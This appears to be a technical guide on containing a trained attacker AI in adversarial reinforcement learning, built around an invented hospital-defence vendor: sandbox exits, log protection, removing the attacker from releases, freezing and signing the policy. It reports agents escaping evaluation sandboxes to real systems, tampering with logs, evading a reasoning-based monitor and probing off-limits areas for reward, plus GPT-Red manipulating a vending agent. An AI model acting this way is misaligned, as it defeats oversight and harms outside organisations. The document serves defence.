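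Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The first two it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

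The objection is hard to dismiss. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A vendor that reviews a random 1% of its runs has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of six bad runs.

In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It had found the incident in August, among transcripts that the first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

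Anthropic also revised its July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models because the models kept stating that everything around them was simulated. It now thinks the models disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from their statements.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It has added a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before they run. It has also asked outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to containment practices.

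### What carries over to a trained attacker

The failures were in the environment and its supervision, and a training-time adversary would run in the same kind of environment. Anthropic's case shows that a boundary may not exist if nobody checks it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but it still failed because of unknown flaws, so testing alone isn't enough. The hospital vendor can't use the incident rate of six runs in 141,006 to estimate the risk from an attacker that can only choose from a fixed menu of moves.

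For a language-model attacker, the risk may well be higher than in these evaluations. OpenAI found that its production prompts and harness (the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools) could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A vendor can tell a trained attacker which targets are off limits, but it cannot train away the willingness to attack, because attacking is the model's purpose, so confinement depends more on the environment.

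Tasks that an agent can't solve are another concern. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. It is difficult to ensure this in adversarial training, because the defender is supposed to improve until the attacker rarely wins. The vendor can at least let the attacker give up on an episode without penalty, and make sure nothing outside the simulation can earn it a reward.

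### List every way out

Before the first run, the vendor lists every connection that leaves the training environment. The list must include indirect connections, where a training machine can reach an internal service that can reach the internet. It should also include engineers' logins and stored files. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes technical controls that now deny high-risk workloads direct and indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific needs.

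In an invented example, the hospital vendor finds six connections:

| Connection | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Installs software | Install everything first, then disconnect |
| Hosted language model | Runs the encoder | Replace with a local copy |
| Link to the hospital | Supplies the network map | Import the map once as a file, then remove the link |
| Engineers' remote login | Maintenance | Close during runs |
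| Checkpoint storage | Saves trained weights | Give access to the trainer only |
| Log server | Monitoring | Allow sending only |

Only the last two stay open during a run, and the attacker can use neither directly. Running the encoder locally uses some of the vendor's computing power, but it removes a connection and its access key. Where a hosted model is unavoidable, Anthropic's practices allow a connection only to that model and keep the access key outside the sandbox.

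### Use simulated targets and worthless credentials

The attacker should train against copies, with data and passwords that are useless anywhere else. Control 8.33 of ISO/IEC 27001, on selecting and protecting test information, covers part of this. GPT-Red's training uses simulated data when the goal involves stealing private data. The fixed insertion point limits what the finished attack can alter, but not what the attacker can do in its terminal while preparing the attack.

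The names used in a simulation need as much care as passwords. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. The hospital vendor can avoid this by giving every simulated machine a name ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing and which no one can register.

Suppose the simulator needs 2,400 account passwords. The vendor generates them at random instead of copying the hospital's, and gives the hospital's security team their fingerprints (scrambled versions that can be matched to a password but don't reveal it). If the real login system receives one of these passwords, something has leaked from training, and the team gets an immediate warning.

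The simulation still has to resemble the hospital's network, or the defender will learn little. The vendor can keep the real layout, meaning which machines connect to which, and replace everything that identifies the machines. Even without those details, the layout is useful to an intruder, so it should stay inside the training environment.

### Put each role behind its own boundary

The attacker, target, scorer and trainer should run as separate services with separate accounts. An attacker with write access to the scorer could raise its own reward without getting better at attacking, and one with write access to the trainer could change its own weights or the defender's.

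Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a loop of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It trains a language model to get past the filters around a financial-services assistant. Each round has five steps:

1. A goal generator produces four goals, and the attacker writes 12 attacks for each, making 48.
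2. The loop sends each attack to the target and passes the response to a scorer suited to that goal.
3. The code removes near-duplicates and attempts that are unsuitable for training.
4. The trainer receives the finished batch, with its scores already converted into advantages, and updates the attacker.
5. The attacker reloads with its new weights.

The trainer never contacts the target or the scorer. If the target returns nothing or the scorer's output is unreadable, the code provisionally counts the attack as a failure and then leaves it out of training, so the attacker gains nothing by breaking either service.

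The bank's design is a good starting point, but it isn't evidence of containment. Liu, Kemik and colleagues justify the boundaries between components by saying they make the components easier to swap, and did not test whether an attacker could cross them. The goal generator and the scorer share a service, so a fault in one could affect the other. A hospital vendor that wants containment should also run those two as separate services.

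Boundaries also don't prevent a scorer from making mistakes when nobody has tampered with it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues selected 274 apparent successes whose recorded explanations looked doubtful, and one of the researchers confirmed by hand that none had achieved its goal. A different scoring model rejected 223 of the 274 (81%). These figures don't give the overall error rate because the researchers deliberately chose doubtful cases. Such mistakes matter for confinement because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing off-limits parts of their environment, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs.

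### Deny outgoing traffic and test the block

The network should block every outgoing connection except those on the approved list. SP 800-53 calls this "deny by default, allow by exception" in control SC-7(5). OpenAI's new design enforces the restriction at the sandbox and again in the surrounding cluster, and prevents workloads from changing their own network limits. The second layer adds much protection only if the two fail independently. If the same administrator account controls both, an attacker who steals its password can disable both.

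Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The hospital vendor could run a script on each training machine to attempt 40 connections that should fail and two that should succeed. The script has to run on every machine because, if one of 64 has the wrong settings, checking a single random machine has a 1.6% chance of finding it. The vendor should also run the script from time to time on a machine deliberately left open, to confirm that the script can detect a problem.

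A script finds only the mistakes that its writer thought of. It would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations, but not an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore also recommends having the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. People should supervise this test closely, and it should run without an internet connection, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

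Anthropic advises testers to state a language-model attacker's permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. A description may turn out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's own evaluations, but an instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake.

### Keep logs and alerts out of reach

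An attacker that can edit the record of its actions can hide an escape. Under control AU-9(2) of SP 800-53, organisations store audit records on a physically different system from the one the records describe. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

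The alerts should depend on what the attacker does as well as on its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The live monitors that block actions reliably caught the behaviour.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. According to the security news site The Record, Irregular has argued that existing monitoring tools are poorly suited to evaluation logs and may produce many false positives, and that there is too much traffic for manual review alone. The workload is a real problem, although one critic called the company's post "full of excuses". If the hospital vendor runs 20,000 episodes a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff have 100 alerts to check, which takes almost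 17 hours at ten minutes each. Blocking traffic by default helps because an attempt to connect to an unapproved address is then unusual in itself. If that rule wrongly flags only 0.01% of episodes, it produces two alerts a day, few enough for the vendor to stop the run each time.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the training run. At OpenAI, a team saw warning signs in May, and evaluations continued into July. The hospital vendor should name who can halt training and who can approve a restart, and set the run to stop automatically if nobody answers an alert.

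If every alert during training reduces the attacker's reward, the attacker may learn to avoid alerts instead of avoiding the forbidden action. Anthropic modified its classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid creating this incentive. One simple approach is to stop a flagged episode and leave it out of the training batch, as the bank's loop does with failed measurements.

### Moving an attack to a live system on purpose

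Builders sometimes test the attacker on a real target. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers in the messaging service Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise in. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It tested many messages in the simulation before attacking the production system, and it achieved all three goals.

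Here the move from simulation to production was planned, whereas the agents in the July incidents reached real systems that nobody had given them access to. The possible losses were also small. Selling one $100 item for $0.50 costs $99.50, and the minimum price limited the discount. But cancelling an order affects a customer, who may not have agreed to take part in an experiment.

An authorised crossing needs:

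- written permission from the owner of the live system and from anyone else whom the test could affect
- a list of permitted targets and actions, with everything else forbidden
- a limit on the possible damage, such as a maximum amount of money or number of machines
- a start and end time, and temporary credentials that expire with the test
- a person who watches throughout and can stop the test immediately
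- a tested way to undo each permitted action
- a log that the attacker cannot change, and a check afterwards that nothing remains on the live system

Giving a model internet access does not authorise everything it might do there. In an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic now plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go beyond the declared scope.

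The vendor can often avoid connecting the attacker to the real network by recording an attack in the simulation and having a person replay it. The hospital vendor might replay three recorded attacks one evening against two spare workstations, with the hospital's security team watching and every clinical machine excluded. This is a weaker test of the defender, because a recorded attack cannot adapt when the real network responds differently. For a hospital, the weaker test is probably worth accepting because the attacker never leaves the training environment.

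## Removing the attacker from what is shipped

When training ends, the vendor has a working defender and the material used to produce it: the attacker's code and weights, the simulator, prompts, recorded attacks, and access keys for the training machines. Some of this material can easily end up in the release, meaning everything the vendor ships to run the system. A vendor might say that the attacker "is disabled" whether the release contains all of this material or none of it, so a customer needs to know how the vendor disabled it.

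### Four ways to disable an attacker

The table lists four methods from weakest to strongest, with one mistake that would defeat each.

| Method | Attack material still in the product | A mistake that brings the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| A setting turns it off | All of it | Someone copies a training settings file onto a live server |
| A permission blocks it | All of it | An engineer runs the service from an administrator account to fix an unrelated fault |
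| The build leaves out its code | Weights, prompts, adapters, stored attacks, credentials | Someone installs the training package to investigate a bug |
| The release also leaves out everything else | None | A later update includes a whole training folder |

A setting works only while every copy of it is correct. The vendor also has to decide what the program does when its settings file is missing or damaged, because it may fall back on the values its developers used in training.

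Operating system permissions prevent the service from reading the attacker's files or opening the connections an attack needs, so a wrong setting alone is no longer enough to enable an attack. But neither settings nor permissions have any effect once an intruder has copied the files to another computer.

Leaving out the code is less effective at disabling a learned attacker than an ordinary program, because the attacker's skill is in its weights and the code for running a standard neural network is short and freely available. The hospital product already includes such code to run the defender. If the attacker's weights are still on the disk, an intruder may only have to give the defender's loader a different file name.

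An attacker that has been fully removed from the shipped system cannot be switched on. It can return only if somebody delivers it again, most likely the vendor in a later update, so the vendor has to check every release. Full removal is possible only when the attacker has its own weights, because any attack skill in weights it shares with the defender ships with the defender.

### Dead and deactivated code in aircraft

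Aviation engineers have long had rules for software that is present but unused. DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software, distinguishes dead code from deactivated code. *Proposed revision of "6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code"* (Keaton, 2010), a draft for an international standards group, quotes the definitions from the previous version, DO-178B. Dead code cannot run in any operational configuration and doesn't trace to any requirement. Deactivated code is included by design. Developers either never intend it to run, as with an unused part of an older component, or intend it to run only in certain configurations, such as when a particular hardware pin is connected.

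Developers find unused code by running tests based on the requirements and recording which parts of the program run. NASA lists four explanations for the parts that don't run: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code, or deactivated code. Under the standard, developers should remove dead code and check whether its removal calls for new tests.

Deactivated code may stay, but the developer has more to show. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), the developer must:

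- identify the code during planning and tell the certification authority how the design will prevent accidental activation
- design and build a protection mechanism
- develop the code in the same way as the rest of the software

Developers can relax the last requirement for code they never intend to run in any configuration. They may develop it to a lower standard or test it less.

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide from the US aviation regulator, notes that DO-178C corrects "numerous misconceptions" about deactivated code, and advises reviewers to check that applicants use the term correctly. A hospital vendor that ships an attacker for weekly self-tests could reasonably call it deactivated code, provided that it planned this and built a protection mechanism. If the vendor merely discovers an old attacker in the product, it can't use that label to avoid removing it, because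 nobody wrote a requirement for it.

DO-178C does not govern hospital software, and two parts of it fit learned attackers poorly. It relaxes its requirements for code that never runs, which makes sense when the only danger is accidental activation, but a thief can use an attacker that has never run in the product. Measuring which code runs also reveals little about weights, because the same code can run the defender or the attacker depending on which file it loads. A vendor could show that its tests run 100% of the code and still ship an unused file of attack weights.

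### Knight Capital's reused flag

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it accidentally restarted code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The old code, called Power Peg, was part of a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once the market had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest Power Peg.

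In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades.

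Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not review them. During the incident, Knight made the problem worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven working servers, which still contained Power Peg and began to run it too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

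This is good evidence against relying on a setting to keep the attacker off. Knight's technicians were making a routine change to something else, nine years after the decision to leave Power Peg in place. The hospital vendor could repeat the error if it reused a flag that once started self-play, or if the hospital fixed a faulty update by going back to an older release that still contained the attacker. The vendor should therefore retire the attacker's flags permanently and withdraw every release that includes the attacker.

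The comparison has limits. Power Peg was already connected to a real market, whereas the hospital's network attacker can make only simulated moves unless someone connects it to real tools. Power Peg caused harm because it malfunctioned, so retesting it in 2005 might have prevented the losses. But an attacker causes harm when it works as trained, so testing cannot make it safe to leave in place. Knight could have solved its problem by deleting the code from all eight servers, but a vendor that deletes only an attacker's code leaves its weights in place.

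### Ariane 5's unnecessary function

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement.

Each unit had an alignment function, which worked out the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stood on the pad. After lift-off its results were meaningless, because it treated the rocket's motion as sensor error. On Ariane 4 it still ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets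 would have more in common.

During the flight, one of the alignment function's values exceeded 32,767, the largest number its 16-bit format could hold. The developers had found seven variables at risk of this error and protected four, but not this one. The error shut down both the active unit and its backup, which ran the same software. The function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later. No one had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, and the Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

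For the hospital, the case shows that an unneeded component can do damage without attacking anything. If a self-test runs the attacker on the defender's computer and uses up the memory, the defender may stop. The case also shows a gap in the rule about dead code. The alignment function traced to a requirement, but one for an older rocket. A vendor should check whether each requirement still applies to the product it ships.

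The Board's first recommendation, reproduced in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was to switch alignment off immediately after lift-off and to run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it. Switching alignment off, rather than removing it, made sense because the rocket needs it before lift-off. The hospital never needs the attacker, so the vendor can remove it completely.

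Ariane 5 is weaker evidence than Knight about attackers coming back, because nobody had disabled the alignment function. It also did not involve theft or learned skill. The Ariane engineers had an understandable reason for keeping the function, since changing working software can introduce new faults. The vendor should therefore repeat the defender's tests after removing an attacker. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* also advises developers to check whether other processes use a piece of code before removing it, and not to rely on the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) to remove it.

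### One program for training and deployment

Some engineers would rather not build a separate product, because if the program that trains a model differs from the one that runs it, the model may learn to handle inputs it will never receive. Suppose the hospital vendor's training program passes the first 500 characters of each alert to the encoder, but the product passes only the first 200 to save time. If 9% of alerts name the affected machine only after the 200th character, the policy will get an empty field for those alerts, which rarely happened in training.

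*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for coding agents. Researchers often train such agents in a simplified program, but the production version also shortens old conversations, adds stored memories and recovers from failed tool calls. Li and colleagues instead trained their models inside KCoder, a production coding agent, using the same compiled program for training and deployment.

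The drawback is that the program now has a training mode, controlled by a setting. In KCoder, this mode turns off background calls to the language model, such as automatic summaries and memory updates, which could otherwise enter the training data as if the agent had chosen them. Li and colleagues let an operator turn the mode on only when launching the program, so a forgotten settings file can't activate it. They also use an automatic test that runs a short session with one tool use and fails unless the agent makes exactly two requests to the model.

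These are good protections, but they are meant to keep the training data clean, and KCoder contains no attacker. Someone who controls the launch command can still turn training mode on. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that sharing a program doesn't make training and deployment identical, because deployments may use different tools, memory and other settings. Their main experiments compare two learning rules inside the same program, so they don't measure how much the shared program improves the deployed agent.

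The hospital vendor can get most of the benefit without shipping an attacker. The mismatch matters for the defender's side of the system, from the incoming alert to the chosen action, and the vendor can use the same program for that side in training and deployment. The attacker, simulator and reward calculation can run as separate programs that exchange alerts and actions with the defender just as the real network does. In KCoder's training, the software that trains the model and the tests that grade its work are also outside the agent.

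This arrangement makes training somewhat slower. If passing messages between programs adds a millisecond to each of 50 million steps, the total is about 14 extra hours of computing, which the vendor can spread over many machines. That seems acceptable in exchange for a product with no attack setting.

### An inventory of the hospital release

The vendor should take its inventory from the finished installation package rather than the source code, because packaging tools can add files that no developer meant to ship. In this invented example, the vendor installs the package on a clean machine and finds 4,300 files, along with settings, accounts and scheduled tasks.

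The vendor then works out what can load or call each item. It reads the code to find which files the system could open, and records the system's activity during a full set of tests to find which ones it does open. Suppose the system opens 3,100 files during the tests and leaves 1,200 unopened. Of those 1,200, 1,140 belong to standard libraries, 52 are for rare jobs such as restoring a backup, and 8 come from training. The vendor then needs to add tests that cover the 52 files for rare jobs, and remove the 8 from training unless someone can justify keeping them.

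Files that the tests do open also need checking. The defender's parameters, about 3.5 million of them, take up 14 MB at four bytes each, but the policy file in the package is 82 MB because it is a complete training checkpoint. It also contains the attacker's 3.3 million parameters and, for every parameter of either player, two extra numbers that the training method uses. An engineer had saved the whole checkpoint because the product's loader ignored the parts it didn't need.

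The most important entries in the inventory are:

| Item | What can load or call it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file with both players' weights | Decision service | Replace with the defender's weights alone |
| Attack adapter for the language model | Model server, which accepts any adapter in its folder | Remove, and restrict the server to named adapters |
| Attacker's system prompt | Model server | Remove |
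| Simulator with 1,200 attack moves | Self-test command | Remove both |
| 5,000 recorded attacks | Installation test | Replace with 20 harmless alerts |
| Access key for checkpoint storage | Update script | Cancel, and issue a key that can only fetch releases |
| Software that isolates machines | Decision service | Keep, because the defender needs it |

An intruder could use the access key to download the attacker from the vendor, which would undo the rest of the removal work. The key is easy to overlook because it contains no attack skill. The vendor has to cancel the key as well as delete it, since older copies of the release still contain it.

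An intruder could misuse the isolation software too, but the vendor can't remove it without disabling the defender. The inventory should record that reason, so that later engineers don't have to rely on anyone's memory to learn why the software is there. Keaton advises developers to justify any dead code they keep, even if only to themselves, and the same habit is useful for dangerous components that the product does use.

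### Trying to start the attacker

An inventory can miss things, so the vendor next gives the finished release to someone who did not build it and asks that person to start the attacker on an isolated machine. The tester should try:

- every setting and command from the training program, including undocumented ones
- a missing settings file and a damaged one
- an administrator account
- a loader from outside the product, to see whether any file of weights produces scores for 1,200 attack moves
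- every access key in the release, to see what it can download
- a return to each older version that the hospital can still install

The tester should make the same attempts to start the attacker in the training version, where it is present. Suppose 34 of 40 attempts start the attacker there and none of the 40 starts it in the release. The 34 show that the test can detect an attacker. The other six are uninformative because they fail even when the attacker is present. The result doesn't give a probability that the attacker is gone, since the tester chose the attempts and an intruder may think of others.

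The vendor can automate a smaller check for every later build, similar to KCoder's request count. One test alert should cause exactly one call each to the encoder, the policy and the explainer. If a fourth call appears, the build fails until someone explains it.

### Custody of the attacker's weights

Removing the attacker from the release doesn't remove it from the vendor's storage, where someone could still steal it. The vendor may have good reason to keep it. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses before it deploys models widely, and a vendor that works this way needs an attacker for every new generation of models. The customer should therefore ask what happens to the attacker's weights as well as what is in the product.

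A developer can limit access to the attacker by running it as an internal service. Testers submit a defender and receive the results, but never get a copy of the attacker's weights. The hospital vendor might allow five named people to start a test, require a second person's approval, and log every run. An outside evaluator could use the same service.

A vendor that doesn't need a training-time adversary for some time can deactivate it, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it. OpenAI (2026) took these steps with an internal research prototype after it was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Encryption helps only if the key is stored apart from the encrypted files and controlled by someone who doesn't manage their storage.

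Builders can also offer attack-capable models to selected outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security teams. Daybreak Blue includes GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, such as confirming that an exploit works. In testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, Daybreak Blue's Sol to 2%, and ordinary Sol to 1.5%. Because switching models had a much larger effect than removing the guardrails, custody rules should concentrate on who can use which weights. OpenAI also allows companies such as Cisco and IBM to build the models into their own security products, so control over their use depends partly on those companies.

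The hospital vendor has no comparable reason to share its attacker, and must decide when to delete it. An attacker becomes less useful for testing as it ages. Suppose the vendor's first attacker succeeded in 24% of scenarios against the first defender but in only 6 of 200 (3%) against the third. A newly trained attacker succeeds in 36 of the same 200 (18%), including five of those six, so the old attacker finds only one weakness that the new one misses. The old attacker's success rate is low mostly because later defenders trained against its methods.

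Even so, deletion has drawbacks. A later defender may lose its resistance to an old method, and the vendor would no longer have the attacker most likely to reveal this. Recorded attacks are a partial substitute, but they can't adapt to a changed defender. The vendor also loses a fixed standard for comparing versions and can't repeat an old test if a regulator questions it. A cautious rule would be to keep an old attacker until it has found no new weaknesses in two successive defenders, then save its successful attacks under the same restrictions and delete the weights.

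The vendor can compare the cost of keeping the attacker with the cost of retraining it. If training took nine days on 64 machines at $2 per machine-hour, a replacement would cost about $28,000. If the vendor puts the chance of theft at 1% a year and the damage at $5 million, keeping the attacker costs an expected $50,000 a year. Deletion is then cheaper if the vendor won't need the attacker for about seven months or more. This is a rough estimate, because the theft figures are guesses and a replacement would not behave exactly like the original. It also assumes that the vendor keeps the simulator and training code. Those need protection too, because a thief could use them to build an attacker for the same $28,000.

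Deleting one file is rarely enough. If the trainer saved the attacker every hour for nine days, there are 216 checkpoints, or 648 copies if each has two backups. The vendor can make deletion much easier by encrypting all of them under one key from the start. Destroying every copy of that key then makes the checkpoints unreadable, including any on a forgotten backup. Copies that an engineer decrypted and saved elsewhere stay readable, which is another reason to let testers use the attacker without giving them its weights.

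## Freezing the policy and showing that it is the one running

With the attacker gone, the release still contains the defender's policy, which the vendor claims no longer learns. Freezing the weights is fairly easy, because a file changes only if something writes to it. But the hospital cares about the policy's behavior, which depends on more than the weights.

### How behaviour changes while the weights stay the same

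The policy's action at step t can be written as

$$a_t = F(\theta, H, s_t, x_t, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here θ is the weights and x the current input. H is the harness, which for this purpose includes all the software and settings that prepare the policy's inputs and carry out its actions. The internal state, s, is whatever the system has kept from earlier steps, and ε is chance, which covers both deliberate random choices and small numerical differences. The state also changes from step to step:

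$$s_{t+1} = G(\theta, H, s_t, x_t)$$

Freezing the weights holds θ constant, but the same input can still lead to a different action if any of the other terms changes.

One common cause is normalisation. Neural networks learn better when their inputs have similar scales, so the training code subtracts each measurement's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a workstation makes 35 logins in a minute. If the average in training was 20 and the standard deviation 5, the policy receives (35 − 20)/5 = 3.0 and isolates the machine. If the product keeps updating these statistics and a busy month raises the average to 30 and the standard deviation to 6, the policy receives about 0.8 for the same 35 logins and does nothing. An intruder could cause this shift by slowly raising the number of logins. The vendor can avoid the problem by shipping the training statistics as constants.

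A policy may also have a recurrent state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step and carries to the next. This state has to keep changing in use, because it lets the policy connect a failed login with a file transfer ten minutes later. However, the policy may run for much longer in use than it did in training. If training episodes lasted 500 steps and the policy acts every ten seconds, each episode covered about 83 minutes, while 30 days without a reset takes 259,200 steps. The vendor should either reset the state every 500 steps or test the policy over runs as long as the hospital's.

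Stored history can also change what a system does after its policy is frozen. In SENTINEL-RL, the policy's input comes from a database of logins that grows continuously. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also compare the policy's output probabilities with historical frequencies when deciding which alerts to pass to people. As the history grows, the same probabilities may lead to a different decision. Similarly, a language model that looks up documents before answering may answer differently when those documents change.

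The harness can change what an action does. Suppose the hospital's policy outputs a number from 0 to 1,800, and numbers 601 to 1,200 isolate machines 1 to 600 on an alphabetical list. Action 713 isolates machine 113. If the hospital adds a machine at position 40 and retires the last one on the list, action 713 now isolates the machine that used to be number 112. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls the harness boundary a "training-frozen interface". The interface should stay frozen after training too, because the policy learned to work only with that one.

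Some policies give each action a probability and then draw one at random. If isolation has a probability of 0.9 and waiting 0.1, the policy will wait about one time in ten in identical circumstances. This randomness may be useful, since an intruder may find a predictable defender easier to beat. The vendor of such a policy freezes the probabilities and records every draw, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later.

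Updating a numerical library or switching processors can change the last digits of every score. Converting the trained network into the format used in the product can change the scores by more, so the vendor should freeze and test the converted version.

### A checklist for the freeze

The vendor can turn this into a checklist that marks each item as fixed, reset, or allowed to vary within a stated limit. For the hospital it might look like this:

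| Item | Mark | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Fixed | One approved file |
| Encoder's weights and prompt | Fixed | Same release as the policy |
| Input averages and standard deviations | Fixed | Values from training |
| Action table | Fixed | Each number tied to a machine's permanent identifier |
| Tools that isolate and reconnect machines | Fixed | Same commands and default settings |
| Alert thresholds and action limits | Fixed | One approved settings file |
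| Numerical libraries and drivers | Fixed | Exact versions |
| Recurrent state | Reset | Every 500 steps and after a restart |
| Encoder's conversation history | Reset | After every alert |
| Login history | Varies | Last 24 hours only |
| Random draws | Varies | Frozen probabilities, with every draw logged |
| Numerical differences | Varies | No score moves by more than 0.0001 |
| Network measurements | Varies | Within the tested ranges; otherwise an analyst decides |

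The limits in this checklist need as much thought as the marks. If the policy uses a 24-hour login history, an intruder can influence its input for at most a day. With an unlimited history, that influence could build up for months. Agents that rewrite their own memory or prompts would fail the checklist even if the underlying model is frozen.

If an item doesn't fit any of the three marks, the vendor should treat it as unfrozen and say so. A contract can include the table instead of the statement "the policy is frozen", which is too vague.

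### Closing every way to write to the weights

The procedure for freezing the weights has six steps:

1. Export the policy in a format that can only calculate outputs. Leave out the reward code and the optimiser, which is the part of the training software that adjusts the weights.
2. List every account, script and service that can write to the folder containing the weights, and remove that permission from all of them except the installer.
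3. Mount the folder as read-only, so that the operating system refuses any attempt to write to it.
4. Calculate a hash (a fingerprint) of every file and sign the list of hashes.
5. Check the signature and the hashes whenever the service starts, and refuse to load files that fail.
6. Record the hash of the loaded weights with every decision.

The first step prevents accidental learning but does little against an intruder, who can bring an optimiser, so the second and third steps matter more for security. In an invented example, the hospital vendor finds five things that can write to the folder: the update script, the backup system, a remote support account, the policy service itself, and a nightly job from training that saves new normalisation statistics. Only the update script needs this access, and only during an installation.

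A read-only folder doesn't protect the weights completely, because an administrator can make it writable again. The service also copies the weights into memory when it starts, and a program with enough privileges can change that copy without changing the file. The hospital's policy takes up only 14 MB, so the service can recalculate the hash of the copy in memory every hour with very little computation.

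If the fifth step stops the service from loading, the hospital is left without a defender. SENTINEL-RL has an emergency switch that returns the system to rule-based monitoring in under a minute. The hospital could similarly fall back on simple rules, and its staff should get an alert when this happens.

### Signing the model

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length string. Changing one weight in the policy file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A signature then links the string to whoever approved the file.

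The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops a tool for signing machine learning models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version in April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and OpenSSF (2025) followed in June with a specification called OMS. The tool works with models of any format or size. It produces a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model's folder, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The vendor should put everything that the checklist marks as fixed into that folder, including prompts, settings and the action table, because a signature on the weights alone would not reveal a changed prompt.

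To verify a model, the user supplies the files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Without the expected identity, an intruder could replace the model, sign the replacement under another name and pass verification.

OpenSSF supports several ways of signing. With Sigstore, a free signing service, a certificate identifies the signer. Sigstore's *Security model* also describes a log of signatures, which a vendor could check for any it did not make. A hospital whose defence system has no internet connection may prefer an ordinary pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key and signs the policy with it, and the hospital uses the public key to check the signature. If the vendor left the private key on the hospital's servers, an intruder could use it to sign a different policy.

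### SENTINEL-RL and the switch between versions

SENTINEL-RL runs its policy as a separate service and selects the active version with an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads from the operating system. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed this as a safety feature, since an operator can replace a badly performing policy without reinstalling the system. Engineers can also run a new policy in shadow alongside the active one. Before deployment, each new policy must keep its recall (the share of real attacks it detects) above a minimum on unseen data. A log that nobody can edit records the policy version, the state of the network and the chosen action for every decision.

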